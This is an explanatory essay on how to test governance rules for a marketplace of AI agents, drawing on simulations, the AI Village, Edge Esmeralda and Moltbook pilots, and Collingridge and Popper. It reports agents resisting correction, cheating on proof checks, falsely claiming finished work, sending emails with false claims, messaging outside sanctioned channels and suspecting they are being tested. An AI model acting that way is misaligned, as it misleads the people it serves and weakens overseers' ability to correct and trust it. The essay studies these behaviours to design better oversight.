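Speeding up the agents doesn't speed up the people who deal with them. If a person needs a day to settle a dispute, more than two months will pass in a simulation that runs 70 times faster than real time. The company would have to pause the simulation for each dispute or have software stand in for the person, and the software might decide differently. *Emergence World* has a similar problem because its agents read live news, so a faster version would need recorded news.

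### Starting late or projecting forward

A tester can sometimes find the problems of an old community sooner by starting the test with the conditions an old community would have. Butler and Finelli pointed out that, if failure rates change over time, a tester has to put the system into the state it would have reached by the time being tested. For a marketplace, this could mean starting with 500 rules, a long list of unpaid fines and an almost empty compensation fund. Rehm's law that removed a fisher only when a shortage came later would have shown its effect at once if the test had started with few fish in the lake.

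A tester could have found one fault in the mixed world on the first day by submitting a proposal for a new agent. The fault came up there after most of the agents had died, when the survivors tried to add a new one called Lux. The software agent that carries out decisions marked the proposal as done, and the survivors prepared a welcome and published a letter to the newcomer, but Lux never appeared. In the Claude and Gemini worlds, nobody died, so no agent had a reason to discover the problem.

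Giving agents an invented history only works for states that the tester thinks of, and the history has to be realistic. Agents given a diary of past quarrels may not act like agents that lived through them. The tester could check this by running a few communities for a long time and comparing them with those given invented histories.

A short run can reveal the course of other slow effects. If the compensation fund starts with 10,000 credits and loses 50 a day, it will be empty after 200 days. Every 15-day trial will end without a failure and with more than 9,000 credits in the fund, but anyone who reads the accounts can see that the fund is running out. The company should therefore record quantities that drift, such as funds, debts and the number of rules, as well as whether each trial ended in failure.

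Projections become less reliable as they move further from the data. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, ran five models on 134 tasks for 12 hours and found that average performance followed a smooth curve almost exactly. At 12 hours, the fitted curves put Claude Opus 4.8 at about 51 percent and GLM 5.1 at about 38. GLM learns more slowly but has a higher estimated ceiling, so it would overtake Claude after about 15 days if both curves continued, which is 30 times the length of the runs. A small error in either curve would move that date a long way or remove the crossing. The close fit over 12 hours also doesn't show that agents will keep following the same curve for two weeks.

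### Long tests go out of date

A long test also has a weakness, because owners may have changed models by the time it ends. The published *Emergence World* runs began on 29 March 2026 with models including Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash. By 17 August, Ruby on Rails (2026), a web software project, was publishing coding scores for Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. A year-long test started on the same day as those runs would still have had more than seven months left.

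The sceptic's long-term test is therefore hard to carry out. If the company keeps the same models for the whole year, it gets evidence about a population that many owners have left. If it lets owners change models, it observes a series of different populations for a few months each. The second record is more useful because the company's rules will have to survive such changes.

But a marketplace gathers this evidence slowly. After its rules have gone through five model changes without a failure, the chance that the next change will cause one could still be as high as 45 percent, by the same calculation as for clean runs. The company can add to the evidence by replacing models mid-simulation. It could start half of its simulations with older models, switch to newer ones after a simulated month and see what breaks. This test can't include models that don't exist yet.

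### Which slow effects a tester can speed up

How far a short test can stand in for a long one depends on what makes an effect slow.

| Slow effect | What it waits for | Whether a tester can speed it up |
|---|---|---|
| Agents learn, take revenge or find loopholes | Interactions between agents | Mostly, by skipping idle time |
| Rare accidents | A large number of deals | Yes, with parallel runs, if the risk doesn't change with age |
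| Funds run dry or rules pile up | A particular state of the community | Mostly, by starting in that state or measuring the trend |
| Owners rewrite their agents' instructions | Decisions by people with money at stake | Only by guessing what they would write |
| Outsiders invent new attacks | Time, skill and a reason to attack | Partly, by paying people to attack |
| Providers release new models | Work at other companies | No |

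Premise 4 is therefore too broad. Many effects appear late in a community's life only because the agents spend most of their time waiting, or because the community takes a while to run into problems. A tester with enough money and some imagination can produce these effects in days.

Short tests are much more likely to miss effects that depend on people and companies outside the simulation. An owner whose agent loses $5,000 to a competitor may spend the weekend rewriting the agent's instructions, and other owners may copy the result. Running the simulation faster will not show what they come up with, because they have not yet had a reason to think about it.

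## What pilots with real agents have added

The company needs a pilot partly because it can't learn how owners react to losing money without letting some of them lose a little. The company invents the tasks, customers and attacks in a simulation, whereas agents in a pilot work for people who want something from them, write to strangers who never agreed to take part, and attract outsiders who may try to exploit them.

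AI Village, a project of the British non-profit AI Digest, gives agents from competing AI companies a new goal most weeks and lets them pursue it on the open internet. Edge Esmeralda, a temporary village in California, offered its residents personal agents in June 2026. Researchers have studied Moltbook, a public social network for agents, much as they would a pilot, though it is not strictly one.

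| Deployment | Agents | Length | Main rules | Rules compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | 4 at first, 27 by mid-2026 | Every weekday since 1 April 2025 | Assigned goals; limits on contacting people, tightened over time | One goal repeated without the shared chat |
| Edge Esmeralda | 239 | Four weeks | Introductions need both people's consent; agents judge proposals for a $10,000 fund | None |
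| Moltbook | More than 2.8 million registered | Since late January 2026 | Registration with a key; votes and a reputation score | None; researchers only observed |

### Strangers who get the emails

Each agent in AI Village has its own computer and email account, and the agents share a group chat. In late 2025, AI Digest asked them to reduce global poverty and then to create a popular puzzle game. Within two weeks, the agents running on Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that most of the emails contained false claims. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

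One false claim became more exaggerated as agents repeated it. The charity Heifer International twice declined to use the agents' tool for finding welfare benefits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that the charity had declined the tool but "validated" it, and soon agents were writing that Heifer was deploying it globally. Claude Opus 4.1 repeated this even though its memory contained the rejection.

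A simulation might have revealed the exaggeration, but the pilot also had real recipients, who could complain. When AI Digest asked for "acts of kindness" that December, agents sent thank-you emails that some people regarded as spam. Willison (2026), a software developer, objects that such experiments "steal time from people" and wants a human operator to check any outgoing action that affects others.

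After these episodes, AI Digest first told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the later rules. An agent must request approval before it contacts a person or posts on a site meant for people, and AI Digest approves the request if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient. Agents may still reply to people who wrote first, and may contact outside AI agents freely.

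This is still a declared rule, because an agent with its own email account could send a message without asking. A mail server that held each first message until somebody approved it would enforce the rule. The difference between declaring a rule and enforcing it may matter even when agents expect to be caught. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 maths problems. Their instructions warned that any attempt to bypass proof checking would be detected and earn no credit, but some agents cheated anyway.

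Agents in AI Village have also resisted correction. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes agents that spent a day looking for a document they had imagined. When people told them it didn't exist, they took this for gaslighting. In one game, agents voted another agent out after a technical failure and let the vote stand even after an administrator explained what had happened. If the marketplace company wants its staff to be able to reverse agents' decisions, it should build that power into the software rather than rely on agents to accept what the staff tell them.

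Even when consequences are real, agents may not believe they are. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that by late 2025, agents in AI Village often assumed they were in training or a test. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave the correct date and added "in this simulation". Suspicious agents can therefore cause some of the same trouble in a pilot as in a simulated trial.

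### Agents with owners

AI Digest sets the goals in AI Village, so its agents don't represent owners with competing interests. The trial at Edge Esmeralda was closer to the planned marketplace in this respect. Anyone staying for more than a day could claim an agent that had its own memory and could read the village calendar, sign its owner up for events and negotiate with other agents. *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* (Kosters, Law and Vendrov, 2026) is the organisers' account.

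Agents negotiated over whom their owners should meet. The matching service found 9,688 possible connections and showed people 572 of them, of which they accepted 147. The median successful negotiation between agents took 4.9 seconds, but the median time from finding a match to both people accepting it was 20 hours. Some residents were offered more promising conversations than they could fit into the day. If the organisers had judged their rules by the number of introductions, they would have counted this overload as a success.

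The agents also used up their shared computing credits. Each agent could serve its owner well and still contribute to the shortage. A cap on each agent's use would be an obvious rule to try next time.

Agents also misrepresented their owners, inventing personal details about them and attributing ideas to them that they had never had. Such errors matter more when agents make decisions for people. Residents used their agents to create 82 personas, called Sims, to judge 35 proposals for spending a community fund. In each of ten rounds, every Sim estimated how much additional good each proposal would do at different levels of funding, and software combined the estimates into an allocation of $1,000. The residents had helped write the values their Sims applied, but nobody asked them to confirm the final allocation before it was recorded in a public ledger. One owner said their Sim had voted much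 as they would have, while another had to correct a vote.

It is unclear whether the Sims' decisions moved real money. Kosters and colleagues write that the Sims allocated the fund, but Nodes Digest, a newsletter, calls the allocations simulated and says that no agent had the authority to carry out its recommendations. If the Sims' decisions moved no money, the trial is weaker evidence about how agents handle real funds.

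On a separate forum, agents wrote 469 posts and worked on a "living constitution". Kosters and colleagues don't report that anyone adopted it, so the trial shows that agents can draft rules together, but not what happens once those rules apply. Drafting could also become a problem. Kozobarich describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall in which agents expanded a constitution from 200 words to nearly 10,000 and spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

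The organisers changed some things during the month. The system for setting up agents failed when dozens of people tried to create them at the same workshop, and the organisers repaired it with help from the hosting company. In the second week, they encouraged residents to bring an editable summary of themselves from the chatbot they normally used. But they didn't try different rules side by side. Next time, they want to compare activities led by people, activities led by agents with human approval, and a mixture of the two.

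### A site open to anyone

Moltbook had far more agents than either trial, and it drew outsiders' attention in its first weeks. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of the site, cites a Wiz report that an exposed database revealed millions of API keys. An API key works like a password for a program, so someone who has an agent's key may be able to post in its name. A simulation of Moltbook's voting rules would not have revealed this weakness, because it was in the site's database.

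The weakness also makes the site's record harder to interpret. Wiz found that the site could not tell agents driven by a language model from simple scripts, and people with stolen keys may also have posted. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) therefore advises caution in interpreting the network of interactions, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether posting there is social or only looks that way. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), however, treats every participant as an agent driven by a language model.

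Subject to these reservations, the studies suggest that the reward system affected what agents wrote. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis that found attention was very unequal, with the top 10 percent of posts receiving 96.64 percent of all upvotes.

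The votes may have made agents conform, but agents may also have chosen communities whose style already suited them, or copied recent posts without regard to votes. Researchers could test this by hiding the scores in a random half of the site's roughly 17,900 sub-forums. Feng and colleagues found that agents enforce norms across community boundaries, so the two halves would still affect each other. An agent that learned to chase votes in one sub-forum might behave the same way where the scores were hidden.

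Researchers can also invite attacks without opening a site to everyone. *Agents of Chaos* studied how agents with owners, email accounts and permanent storage on an isolated server dealt with people and with each other. In one scenario that Kozobarich describes, two agents correctly rejected an attempt to deceive them. But both had relied on the same account, which an attacker might have taken over, and then treated their agreement as independent confirmation. A count of successful deceptions would not show how close the agents came to failing.

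### When everything changes at once

AI Village has run for well over a year, but AI Digest has changed its goals, models, hours and rules along the way, so it isn't a long-term test of one rule set. The effects of these changes are hard to separate. For example, agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025, while more capable agents with the same goal and a similar number of hours raised $510 a year later.

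By the second fundraiser, viewers could no longer write in the group chat, and agents had rules against contacting strangers. The models had also changed, and a fundraiser run by AI agents was no longer a novelty. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, thinks donations fell mainly because fewer people were excited to follow along, partly due to the closed chat. Kozobarich adds that the agents put more effort into proving their campaign was trustworthy than into reaching donors. The rules that protected strangers from spam may have reduced donations, but nobody can work out by how much from these two totals.

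AI Digest came closest to comparing rules when it had agents compete at playing games. Agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others copied their choices and scored more points than they would have alone. When AI Digest repeated the task without the shared chat, agents stayed with whatever game they had found first. This is better evidence than the fundraisers because AI Digest deliberately changed one feature. But Tekofsky reports no figures for the repeats, and AI Village generally has only one long-lived agent per model, so it is hard to separate a model's usual behaviour from habits that one agent picked up. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded so many supposed software bugs in its memory that it came to expect another whenever it misclicked.

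In another test, AI Digest ran two agents on Claude Opus 4.5 at the same time for four months, with different software around the model, and noticed no major difference in competence. Because the agents ran at the same time, a new model or a loss of public interest would have affected both. The test didn't compare rules, but AI Digest could compare them in the same way.

### A pilot that compares rules

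The company opens in a month, so its pilot would have to be the first six months of business, with limits on membership and spending. It could divide a thousand agents among 20 separate marketplaces of 50 each. Ten marketplaces would refund cheated buyers and tell agents not to cheat. The other ten would also take a deposit from each seller and charge rising fines. Everything else would be the same, so the company could attribute a difference to the deposits and fines together. It would need more versions to separate their effects.

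The company should assign owners to marketplaces at random, keep all of an owner's agents in one marketplace, and randomly choose which marketplaces get the fines. If owners could choose, honest sellers might prefer the stricter marketplaces and make the fines look effective. Some owners will still leave. If cheats leave the marketplaces with fines, cheating there will fall, but the company should also count the departures, since some honest sellers may have left.

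Agents in the same marketplace influence each other, so the experiment has 20 independent cases rather than a thousand. With only four marketplaces, there would be six ways to choose the two that get fines, so those two would both do better than the other two one time in six even if the fines had no effect. With 20 marketplaces, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such a clear split.

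AI Village cost about $10,000 a month when it ran about 15 agents for 20 hours a week. At that rate, a thousand agents would cost about $4 million over six months, but in a marketplace the agents' owners would pay most of this.

Before the first trade, the company should write down what it expects to happen. Edge Esmeralda (2026) published predictions a few weeks before its village opened. Some could have turned out false, such as the prediction that agents would form stable conventions within a week and that these would differ between parts of the village. But the organisers wrote "We expect a mix" about whether agents would adopt strategies their owners wouldn't endorse, and almost any result would confirm that. They also expected people with active agents to make more new connections than people with dormant ones. Sociable people may use their agents more, so such a difference wouldn't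 show that the agents caused the connections.

A useful prediction for the marketplace would be that fines will cause at least a 4-percentage-point reduction in the share of orders in which buyers are cheated. The company could add that it will drop the fines if the reduction is less than 1 percentage point.

**Measures.** Besides violations, the company should record whether buyers received what they paid for, how prices compared with costs, how many honest sellers it fined and whether outsiders complained. It should take these figures from payment records and the people involved, because agents' reports are unreliable. In AI Village, Claude Opus 4 claimed to have finished more than 50 benchmark tests but had done only a fraction of them.

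A measure can also lose its value once agents aim for it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes a system for group decisions in which agents ranked proposed statements until one won. The procedure guaranteed a consensus but tended to produce bland statements that nobody objected to. If the company rewards sellers' agents for having few disputes, the agents may learn to discourage complaints.

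**Shocks.** Six quiet months would reveal little about emergencies, so the company should cause some small ones. The earlier deployments suggest several.

| Planned shock | Where something similar happened | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Testers introduce a false claim about a supplier | An AI Village agent invented a 93-person contact list, which cost the group more than eight hours | How many agents repeat the claim, and for how long after a correction |
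| A shared resource runs short | Edge Esmeralda's computing credits | Which owners go without, and whether trade continues |
| Testers take over a few agents' accounts | Moltbook's exposed keys | Losses before the company locks the accounts |
| An impostor claims to be an owner | *Agents of Chaos* | Money released, and how the agents checked the claim |

The company should randomly choose the week in which each marketplace gets each shock. If all 20 marketplaces got the same shock in the week that a provider released a new model, the company could not tell the two effects apart.

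The pilot's separation from the outside world also needs testing, since METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board. The company could mention an invented product in one marketplace and check whether its name appears in the other 19. Software can't stop owners from talking to each other, but the company can ask them at the end of the pilot whether they did.

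The company should decide beforehand what would end the pilot and who has the authority to end it. It might pause one marketplace if buyers lose more than $2,000 in a week without compensation, and pause all of them if an agent gets into a computer system outside the pilot. It could meet Willison's objection by having a person approve every first message to someone who hasn't joined. The results must still include any marketplace the company stops, because dropping it would remove the worst outcomes from the comparison.

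### What six months could establish

A pilot on this scale could detect a fairly large difference in how often common events occur. Suppose the share of orders in which buyers are cheated typically varies by about 3 percentage points between marketplaces with the same rules. The pilot would then have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-point reduction from fines, but would probably miss a 1-point reduction.

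The company would also see things that no simulation could have produced. In six months, an owner could lose money, rewrite an agent's instructions and share the trick with others, and the company could learn whether its fines still deter sellers afterwards. The pilot would probably include at least one real change of models.

Evidence about rare failures would be much weaker. If none of the ten marketplaces with fines collapsed, the risk of collapse within six months could still be as high as 26 percent, by the same calculation used for clean simulated runs. A problem that takes a year to develop would appear in the company's records as a trend at most.

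The results would also depend on who joined. Kosters and colleagues note that Edge City attracts an unusually high proportion of builders, and around 20 residents wrote their own negotiation policies for their agents without anyone suggesting it. Early sellers in a new marketplace may be just as unusual. Later sellers may write worse instructions or be less patient with an agent that makes mistakes.

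Size is another limit, because the company can't learn how a marketplace of a thousand agents behaves by combining the results from 20 small ones. It could make one of the 20 much larger, but a single large marketplace could do well or badly by chance.

Defenses against outside attackers are the hardest to test. If the spending limits hold each marketplace to a few thousand dollars, a skilled thief has little reason to spend a month looking for a way in. The company can pay testers to look for one, but a thief who has found a flaw may wait to use it until there is more to steal.

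## When to adopt rules on incomplete evidence

Even after careful trials, the marketplace company has to choose its rules before it can know how they work over many years. It can open with its best draft, wait for more evidence, or give up the plan. The right choice depends on how likely the draft is to fail, how much harm a failure would do, and whether the company could still change the rules after noticing the failure.

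### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To prevent a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them while they can still change the technology, and they rarely do. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his short version: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

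Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, engineers could easily have changed the car's design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause. The pollution is now obvious, but so much else depends on cars that changing them means changing many other things too. The company could face the same problem with its method of ranking sellers. In the first week, it can change the ranking by editing software. Two years later, owners will have tuned their agents to the ranking, and some will have borrowed money against the sales they expect from it.

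Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible, because he didn't think better forecasts would solve the problem. If a corrigible decision is wrong, people find out quickly and easily, and the mistake does little damage before they fix it.

Croy objects that this ease of correction costs money, and that someone who can't predict mistakes can't know how much to spend on it. In 1908, nobody could have set a sensible budget for monitoring air pollution. But Croy also thinks complete ignorance is unusual. In 1990, for example, people could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the effects of cars. Likewise, the company can't predict how sellers will behave in three years, but it has good reason to expect fake accounts and false claims.

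### Changing one institution at a time

The philosopher Karl Popper defended a related approach to politics in a 1940 lecture, which the blogger leontrolski (2022) reprinted in *Karl Popper on rewrites*. Popper favored piecemeal reformers, who look for the worst evils and change single institutions such as health insurance or the courts, over utopians, who rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. He argued that a piecemeal change that goes wrong does limited damage and is fairly easy to adjust. He also argued that people learn more from such a change, because they can see how one new institution fits in among the old ones.

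Popper thought small social experiments could be realistic, though utopians might disagree. He said that introducing a new tax or opening a shop is a small experiment in the middle of a real society. He agreed that trying out socialism in an isolated village would reveal little.

The marketplace is a small experiment in this sense for the wider economy, but for the agents inside it, all the rules are new at once. The company can still follow some of Popper's advice. Its first rules can target clear evils such as theft rather than try to create an ideal market, and they can use familiar devices such as refunds. The company can later change one rule at a time.

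Small steps can still add up to a bad system. Econlib's *fine tuning policy* points out that American health care, which is widely thought to have serious flaws, grew out of piecemeal changes. In the marketplace, a joining fee, a deposit and a waiting period might each reduce fraud a little but together keep out most honest newcomers.

A more serious objection is that some failures can't be undone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper at first regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, before the full horrors of Soviet policy were widely known. The collectivisation of Soviet farming led to some 10 million deaths, which no later reform could reverse. People may therefore adopt a policy they consider piecemeal and badly misjudge how much harm it can do.

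The company faces the same problem on a much smaller scale. If a rule lets agents share buyers' home addresses, the company can repeal the rule but can't get the addresses back. It can sometimes make an otherwise permanent loss reversible, for example by holding each payment for three days so that it can return the money if a buyer reports a fraud in that time. Honest sellers then wait three days to be paid, which is the kind of drawback Croy had in mind.

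### A worked decision

Suppose the company thinks a draft has a 70 percent chance of working, for a gain of 10, and a 30 percent chance of failing, for a loss of 40. The expected value of opening is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5. Staying closed is worth 0, so the company shouldn't open.

Now suppose the company can catch a failure early and go back to safer rules, which limits the loss to 5. The expected value is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, so the company should open, even though it has no more evidence that the draft works.

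| | Failure costs 40 | Failure costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of opening | −5 | 5.5 |
| Chance of working needed to break even | 80% | 33% |
| Most that a perfect test would be worth | 7 | 1.5 |

The second row shows that the company can act on less evidence when a failure is easier to reverse. It has to be at least 80 percent confident in the draft before opening if a failure would cost 40, but a one-in-three chance of success is enough if a failure would cost 5. The lower threshold also makes the decision less sensitive to the 70 percent estimate, which is partly a guess.

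The last row concerns a test that would reveal for certain whether the draft works. The company would then open only if it did, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average before paying for the test. The test is therefore worth up to 7 if the company would otherwise stay closed, but only 1.5 if it would otherwise open and expect 5.5. This makes the case for long tests much stronger when failures are expensive to reverse.

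Croy's objection still applies. In this example, catching failures early is worth 10.5 if the chance of failure is 30 percent, but only 1.75 if it is 5 percent. Monitoring that costs 3 would be worth buying only in the first case, so the company needs at least a rough estimate of the risk.

### When early correction doesn't happen

The figure of 5.5 assumes that the company catches every failure early. If it catches a share *q* of them, the expected value is −5 + 10.5*q*, so it has to catch about 48 percent of failures to break even, not counting the cost of monitoring.

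Some failures are hard to notice. Suppose sellers' agents keep prices 5 percent too high. Every order still arrives on time, and nobody complains because buyers never see the lower prices they would otherwise have paid. If half of the likely failures are of this kind, *q* can't be higher than 0.5, and the expected value is at most 0.25. Comparing prices with sellers' costs, as in the pilot, would reveal such failures only if the company could get the cost figures.

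Noticing that a rule has failed also isn't enough if somebody gains from keeping it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in a technology form around it and obstruct later attempts to control it. Suppose a rule lists the oldest sellers first, and 400 of the 1,000 agents benefit. If repeal needs 70 percent of the votes, 301 of them can block it. Buyers lose from the rule but have no vote. The company may not want to intervene either, if it earns a commission on every sale and the oldest sellers sell the most. It could discover the problem on day 10 and still lose the full 40.

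### Devices for keeping rules open to change

Designers have proposed several ways to prevent this, and two proposals from 2026 rely heavily on them. Ghoroghi's proposal, published in July, is a constitution for agents that manage buildings. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), from April, describes an economy of agents with different owners, in which agents write the rules for everyday work, software carries them out, and people judge disputes.

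**Amendment thresholds** make some rules harder to change than others. In Ghoroghi's example, an office building normally stays between 21 and 26 degrees in summer. The tenants' agent can agree to raise the upper limit by one degree in return for compensation, and the software only has to log that consent. An absolute ceiling of 28 degrees protects people who have no part in the bargaining. Changing the ceiling requires notice, the consent of every class of party and a human's approval.

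A high threshold also makes mistaken rules hard to change. If 28 degrees turned out to be too hot for older tenants, the building's operator, which saves money on cooling, could refuse to lower the ceiling. A low threshold can let through changes that few agents have read. *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents amend their own constitution. Each agent can propose two amendments per round, and only the ballots cast are counted. With a thousand agents, this could mean 2,000 proposals in a round, some of which might pass by two votes to one because no other agent had read them. Ruan and Zhang require 60 percent of agents to take part in a vote, but then 401 agents out of a thousand can stop any proposal by not voting.

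**Expiry dates** end a rule unless the community renews it. This helps when a minority profits from a bad rule. The 400 agents that benefit from the seller ranking could block its repeal, but if the ranking expired every six months, they would need another 300 votes to keep it. Expiry dates also weaken good rules. If fines for cheating expired, 301 cheats could end them by voting against renewal. Renewal can also become automatic. This seems likely among agents that tend to agree, such as those in the Claude world of *Emergence World*, where almost every vote was in favour. The company could let rules on ranking expire but keep the protections against theft permanent.

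Expanding in stages limits the damage a failure can do. NetX's *VII. The Agent Enterprise Economy* describes a plan in which each stage builds on the one before. A single organisation first runs its own agents under one constitution, then two or more organisations share agents under a jointly negotiated agreement.

But the problem that matters later may not arise in an early stage. Agents that all belong to one organisation have little reason to cheat each other for their owners' benefit, so a year without cheating at the first stage is weak evidence that the rules will prevent it at the second. Each stage also adds people who depend on the current rules, so the rules are harder to change by the time the problem appears. The company should therefore decide in advance what it must observe before each expansion, and include sellers with competing interests from the start.

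**A human power to suspend** lets people stop the system while they work out what went wrong. In AgentCity, a panel of at least five people can freeze operations, amend the constitution and order sanctions. The main difficulty is speed. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) warn in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* that machines make decisions far faster than people can oversee them. If a panel needed six hours to meet, a thousand agents each taking one action a minute would take 360,000 actions in that time.

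Ruan and Zhang have software freeze a task when an agent departs too far from its usual behaviour. This can stop an honest agent that has just changed its strategy, and miss one that has cheated from the beginning. Almeida and colleagues also worry that adding layers of automatic control leaves people with less to decide.

Panel members can be corrupted too. Ruan and Zhang require each member to pay a deposit, and calculate that bribing enough of them would cost 67 to 80 percent of the value of the project at stake. For a $100,000 project and a panel of five, that means four bribes of $20,000 each. They conclude that bribery would be irrational, but anyone who could gain more than $80,000 from it would still profit.

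**Running many communities under different rules** lets people compare the rules, as in the pilot, and limit how many agents a bad rule affects. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge preferred many small units to a few large ones for a similar reason, although small units give up economies of scale. Almeida and colleagues recommend local trials that people document, audit and supervise.

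Splitting the marketplace doesn't reduce the expected loss by itself. One marketplace with a 30 percent chance of losing 40 has an expected loss of 12, and 20 small ones that each have a 30 percent chance of losing 2 have the same expected loss in total. Splitting helps because the company can change the rules in the other marketplaces when the first few fail. This doesn't work if they all fail at once, for example because they share faulty payment software.

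### What testing the two proposals have had

Neither proposal has evidence from real use. Ghoroghi works through one invented event on a summer afternoon, without a dataset or a deployment. An electricity network asks a building to use less power, and a checking program has to keep the building below 28 degrees. The program allows for a 1-degree error in the temperature forecast. It rejects the first plan because the temperature could reach 28.5 degrees, and accepts a second plan with a worst case of 27.9.

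The example shows how the rules would apply, but the result depends on the size of the error. Ghoroghi says the 1-degree margin is only illustrative and that margins in real buildings are often larger. With a margin of 1.2 degrees, the program would have rejected the second plan as well.

Ruan and Zhang list 25 hypotheses and the results that would count against them. Their main experiment would run 200 agents for 200 rounds, ten times under each of four sets of rules. As of their April paper, the experiments were still in progress, and they had completed only pilots with five agents and mock contracts. They state that their claims are hypotheses, not measured results.

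Even a successful experiment would leave some of the devices untested. Software with fixed decision rules will play the human panel, so the results can't show whether real people would act in time. The five agents that vote as a group submit identical rankings, which is the easiest kind of coordination to detect. The people in charge would also have to adjust the default settings from the start to keep the treasury solvent, because under those settings it takes in $51,000 a month and pays out $98,700.

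### Who has to prove what

People who want long tests before rules are adopted put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the rules. Popper's lecture partly supports them, since he held that knowledge of facts has to come from experience and that nobody had enough experience to redesign a whole society. Collingridge's dilemma gives them another reason to wait, because rules adopted as a trial may become too entrenched to remove.

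Supporters of acting sooner answer that communities without designed rules are also untested. Ghoroghi points out that companies are already buying agents for buildings one at a time, and warns that these purchases could harden into "the constitution nobody wrote". Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, argues that agents need shared institutions as well as better alignment of individual models. NetX's *X. The Road Ahead* cites email and social media as technologies that spread before anyone governed them and then became crises. NetX is building a governance system, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its examples show that late governance can go badly, but not that any particular early rules would have worked.

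The reply is strongest when agents will interact whatever the designer does. Suppose the marketplace has a 50 percent chance of working without designed rules, with the same gain of 10 and loss of 40. Its expected value is −15, compared with −5 under the company's draft. If agents are already trading, the draft is the better choice, even though nobody has tested it for long. But if the company can keep the marketplace closed, doing so is worth 0, which is better than either. The company can't justify opening just because a marketplace without rules would be worse.

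Designed rules can also do harm. Ghoroghi compares an imperfect checking program to an imperfect court, which he thinks is categorically different from no court. But an imperfect checking program is not always better than none. In Pitt and colleagues' simulation, frequent checks used up so many resources that they ruined communities whose members all obeyed the rules. A designer therefore still has to compare the proposed rules with what would happen without them.

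The company can require different amounts of evidence for different rules. It could adopt a new order for search results after a week of trials, as long as it can restore the old order before sellers come to depend on the new one. It should require much more evidence before it lets agents share buyers' home addresses. Alternatively, it could send parcels through a depot so that sellers never need the addresses.
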